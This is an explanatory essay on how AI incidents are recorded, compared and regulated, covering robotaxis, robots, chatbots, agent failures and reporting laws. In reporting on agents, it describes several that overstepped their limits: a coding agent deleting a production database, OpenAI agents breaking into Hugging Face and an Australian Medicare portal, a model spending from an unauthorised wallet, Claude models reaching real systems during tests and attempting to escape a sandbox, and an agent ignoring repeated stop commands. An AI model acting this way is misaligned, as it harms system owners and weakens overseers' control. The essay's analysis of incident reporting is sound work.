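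In April 2026, Waymo robotaxis reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, where workers have good reason to assume that no traffic is coming. If nobody is hit, such a trip looks like any other in the statistics. NHTSA has declined to require companies to report near misses, partly because of the extra work, and learns of some through complaints and news coverage.

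Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan during a system failure, stranding some passengers, according to Atherton. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a shared fault can stop many robotaxis at once, possibly across a whole city. An average rate per mile does not show that risk. A useful second measure would be how long stopped robotaxis block roads or delay emergency vehicles, and companies could probably calculate much of this from their own logs.

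### Delivery, humanoid and industrial robots

Most of the records on delivery robots describe property damage. In March 2026, robots from Serve Robotics and Coco crashed into Chicago bus shelters within two days of each other. The Serve robot had reportedly failed to detect the glass. Another Coco robot got stuck on railway tracks and was hit by a train. NHTSA's order concerns motor vehicles, so it probably doesn't cover small robots that travel on the pavement.

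Humanoid robots have fewer recorded incidents. One robot, probably a Unitree G1, reportedly kicked a boy during a public demonstration in Xinjiang in June 2026. Few members of the public have stood near a humanoid robot, so the list of injuries would probably be short even if the robots were quite dangerous. For these robots, hours spent near people would be a better measure of exposure than miles.

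Industrial robots are much more common, but many of them repeat fixed movements, so an injury from one may not qualify as an AI incident. Official workplace records are a better source, because US employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours people work within reach of the machines.

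### Comparing vehicles with chatbots

Injury rates per mile and per conversation can't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a chatbot, because the ranking depends on the units. A robotaxi has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a chatbot contributed to two injuries per million conversations, it would look three times as dangerous as the robotaxi. But if each ride takes ten miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, the robotaxi has 6.7 injury crashes per million rides and looks about three times as dangerous as the chatbot.

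Injuries or deaths per user per year would be a fairer measure, because a year means the same thing for both. Someone who takes 50 ten-mile rides a year travels 500 miles. At Waymo's current rate, the chance of a crash in those 500 miles that injures anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, is about 1 in 3,000.

The equivalent calculation for chatbots is unreliable because the full number of injuries is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025. That comes to about one per 40 million US users, but the figure is a minimum. Waymo has to report every known crash that injures someone, whereas a chatbot case enters the database only if the press hears of it.

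Per-user figures also don't show whether the people harmed were users. Pedestrians hit by a robotaxi didn't choose to use it, and most victims of deepfakes never used the software that made the deepfakes. Deaths and serious injuries per million residents would include these people, but that rate rises as a technology spreads, so it measures the total harm to a population rather than the safety of the technology.

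It may be more useful to compare each system with what people would otherwise use, since a percentage difference has no units. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The British trial of language models for medical advice found no improvement over people's normal sources. For self-harm, the closest equivalent would be the randomised comparison of chatbot versions described earlier.

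## What do companies and regulators record that the news does not?

AI companies keep logs of what their systems did, so they can find failures that no reporter has heard about. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, most of which it discovered or disclosed months after they happened. Regulators collect much less. Apart from the US rules on vehicle crashes, the few laws that require companies to report AI incidents mainly cover catastrophes and certain "high-risk" uses, and none requires companies to publish the reports.

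### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt the wrong refund policy, but the error did no harm until he relied on it and bought a ticket. An agent can do harm without anyone relying on what it writes. In an agent, software gives a language model a goal and some tools, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result so the model can write the next one. If a command is based on a wrong guess, the software may run it before a person has read it.

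In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Someone watching would have had little time to stop the deletion. The service was down for 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers lost reservations and customer records.

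*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. It counts chatbots as agents and separates incidents in which the user took part in every step from those in which the system took the lead. All 12 types of failure it identifies occurred in both groups, but people had different options for responding. A journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered with declarations of love could close the window, while the founder whose database Replit's coding agent deleted found out afterwards. When Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, the people who lost the service had never used the agent.

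The same model can therefore be much more dangerous in one setup than another, depending on how much it can do before a person has to approve it. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely describe this consistently. The company running the agent usually knows what permissions it had and who approved what, but a news story may say only that "an AI" deleted the data. (Approval isn't a complete safeguard either, since people who check a system's suggestions tend to start accepting them without much scrutiny.)

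### How many agent incidents the database has

Atherton sorted 109 records for February to April 2026. Seven were workflow failures involving agents or similar tools, and four of those involved deleted files or databases. In one, an agent organising a desktop allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos. Another five records concerned cybersecurity and misuse. For May to July, Atherton put agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse into one group of 11 records.

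That makes 23 of 257 records, or 9%, but many of these are crimes in which someone used AI as a tool, such as a phishing operation that allegedly used Google's Gemini. At least two of the later 11 are more like the PocketOS case. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta safety researcher who kept telling it to stop. In the other, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who shouldn't have seen it. A narrow count of agents failing at ordinary work would therefore include at least nine records.

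Incident collections miss many agent failures that are already public. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title and found only six in both collections. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. The AIID had six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If its 16 incidents were also 30% of all such incidents, the total would be about 53, but the two collections together have 30. The true total is probably higher than 53, because both collections rely on news reports and tend to include the same well-known cases. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody made public.

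### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later set up a public page for cases of "misalignment", in which a model does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with the first six reports. The framework is voluntary and covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

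A month later the page had 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The four cases added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

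The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about it in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
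| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told |

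OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But 83 days passed between the breach and the email, 29 of them after OpenAI had documented the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government then took another nine days to get the news to his office. The agency that ran the portal apparently hadn't noticed the breach on its own, so a reporter would have had almost no chance of learning about it in June.

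Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence to the contrary. One case became record 1627 in the AI Incident Database. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

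These published cases are probably a small selection. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relies on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Some occurred in real use and others in internal tests, including tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. The episodes include failed attempts, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

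The number is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Mills. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic had made the task impossible to complete any other way, so the 1.5% does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. A company that knows the number of failures and the number of runs can calculate a failure rate, which is almost never possible from news reports.

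The number of cases a company publishes depends partly on how thoroughly it looks for them, so it is a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave. OpenAI has disclosed 19 cases and Anthropic four, but OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that never carried out such a review could miss a similar breach.

### What the disclosures do to the software share

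All of these agents are software-only systems, so their missing records tend to make Paligo's 49% software share too low. Adding only the 23 published cases from OpenAI and Anthropic, as one record each, would raise it to just 49.8%.

The unpublished episodes could change the software share much more, depending on how many would qualify as incidents. If there were 20,000 and 1% of them involved harm or near harm as the AIID's editors define it, the extra 200 records would raise the share to 55%. If all 20,000 qualified, it would be 97%. The lower figure is much more realistic, because a failed attempt in a closed test usually endangers nobody.

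NHTSA expects about 9,100 reportable crashes a year. Adding one year of these to the 1,406 records would raise the share of vehicles and mobile robots to almost 90% and lower software's to about 7%. Each technology's share therefore depends heavily on who has to report what, and no set of records yet covers software and vehicles on equal terms.

News reports are also no longer the only source for the AI Incident Database (AIID). Of five new reports on its home page in mid-November 2026, one was a news article and the others were notices from organisations involved or affected: a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall, a Slovenian medical association, a New York medical school and the research group Epoch AI. The medical school was telling patients that a research project had put their data into AI tools without authorisation. US law generally requires healthcare providers to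 tell patients about privacy breaches, so this incident probably came to light because of a rule unrelated to AI.

### What the law requires companies to report

The main rules on reporting AI incidents differ in who must report, what counts and when they start.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Originally August 2026; now December 2027 for most systems |
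| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | January 2026 |
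| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Broadly the same as California | January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU law include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for these systems. The postponement lasts until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Providers have therefore probably filed few reports under Article 73 so far. Once the article applies, a provider will normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died.

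California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

None of the four rules requires individual reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or share them. California must produce a yearly summary from 2027, but without naming companies. The researchers found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

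The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a voluntary template for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 items, including the type of harm, its severity, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing, but users must complete only seven. The framework creates no authority to receive reports. It is useful because two countries using it would record the same event in the same way. According to McGregor, it prompted work on incident standards at the international standards body ISO and its European counterpart for telecommunications, ETSI.

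A US bill, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as hazard, near-catastrophic failure and security incident, and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary reports. It reached the House in mid-June 2026 and doesn't appear to have become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### A suicide, a scam and a deleted database

Most of the rules would cover none of these three harms, which are among the most typical in recent records: a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, a pensioner loses his savings to a deepfake of a politician, and an agent deletes a small company's database.

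| Rule | Chatbot-linked suicide | Deepfake scam | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Usually not, as a general chatbot isn't high-risk | No | Usually not |
| Article 55 | Possibly, if the developer accepts that the chatbot contributed | Probably not | Unclear |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Probably not | No | No |
| OECD framework | Fits, but voluntary | Fits, but voluntary | Fits, but voluntary |
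| H.R. 9333 | Voluntary at first | Voluntary at first | Voluntary at first |

The suicide comes closest to triggering a legal duty to report, because the EU's definition of a serious incident includes one that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. But the developer is the first to judge whether its chatbot contributed, and OpenAI disputes in court that its chatbot did. In California, a death counts if it results from loss of control of a model, which arguably doesn't describe a chatbot giving a terrible answer to a user's question.

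Scams are the largest group in the AIID's 2026 batches, but no rule in the table clearly covers them. The Taiwanese romance-scam ring allegedly took about $28 million, less than 3% of California's damage threshold. The scammer knows most about the crime but won't report it, and the company whose software made the fake may never learn how a customer used it, so the platform that ran the advert or the bank that sent the money would be a better source.

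How the EU rules treat the deleted database depends on whether lost data amounts to "serious harm to property". The OECD's monitor, which is separate from its reporting framework, classed the PocketOS deletion as harm to property and to the communities relying on the service, but a regulator could easily disagree. OpenAI's voluntary framework would probably cover a similar deletion by an OpenAI agent, since the agent would have acted without authorisation. It's less clear that it would cover a scam in which the model did what its user asked.

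The Medicare breach probably falls below these thresholds too, because it caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. If nobody had disclosed it voluntarily, the Australian government might still not know about it.

### Why companies avoid recording harm

McGregor argues that companies are best placed to record AI incidents but have a strong legal reason not to. To win damages, a person generally has to show that they were harmed. A company's own account of how its product hurt someone can help prove this, and a court can order the company to hand it over. The verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026 and the growing number of suits against OpenAI make writing such an account riskier. Companies still collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws, but avoid calling them harm.

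This argument is based on incentives, without direct evidence of what companies have not recorded, but OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with it. The company published 19 cases of agents misbehaving while it was fighting dozens of lawsuits over deaths and mental illness. Those described in the news mainly involve data and websites, so publishing them creates less legal risk than an internal study of suicides would. However, OpenAI may have published the cases because it considers rogue agents the more urgent technical problem.

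McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers can fix the problem without creating records that opposing lawyers could use. This would probably make products safer, but outsiders would still have no way to learn how many incidents there were.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as break-ins and stolen data. Governments already coordinate reports of software flaws, and companies generally accept that sharing such information helps everyone. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish information on dangerous products, and that authority is still contested. McGregor also warns against forcing security methods onto other kinds of harm, and wants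 governments to label the first collections clearly as security data.

Starting with security incidents is probably the quickest way to get any reporting, and it would have covered the Medicare breach. But it would leave out most of the harm described in the news. Even if all 23 agent and cybersecurity records from February to July 2026 counted as security incidents, they would be only 9% of the AIID's new records. The system would not cover the suicide or the scam until governments expanded it, and companies would have the same reasons to oppose the expansion as they have now.

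### The case for making reports mandatory and public

The strongest reason to require reporting by law is that voluntary reporting penalises honest companies. A company that searches its logs and publishes 19 failures gets bad press for each one, while a rival that publishes nothing looks safer. If every company had to report the same events, a careful company would no longer look worse because it had checked its logs.

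Publishing reports lets other companies and researchers use them. Another company could have checked its own agents' permissions after reading a full account of the PocketOS deletion, and researchers could estimate harm rates, as they already do for Waymo. A confidential report to a state office helps that office, but no one else can use it to check a claim that a product has become safer.

A workable rule would need a threshold well below 50 deaths or $1 billion. It could cover any death or serious injury in which an AI system plausibly played a part, unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and financial or data losses above a fixed amount. Companies would also have to report usage. Platforms and banks would be responsible for reporting scams.

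Fear of lawsuits is a serious objection to public reporting, and US aviation law partly addresses it. The law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of trials for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI reports would let injured people sue while reducing the legal risk of reporting honestly. Some fear would remain, because a victim's lawyer could still use a public report to work out where to look.

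A duty to report what a company discovers could also discourage it from looking. OpenAI found several of its cases only by searching old records, and a less scrupulous company might choose not to search if discovery started a strict reporting deadline. The law would therefore also have to require some monitoring, perhaps with outside checks on a sample of logs.

Some details should stay private, at least for a time. A report on a security weakness should wait until someone has fixed it, and a report on a suicide should not identify the person or reproduce their conversations. Regulators would also receive many doubtful reports, especially about deaths where the chatbot's role is unclear. They could publish these as allegations, as the AIID does, and update them when an investigation ends. The rule should account for these problems, but none of them justifies letting the company whose system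 caused the harm decide what the public learns.
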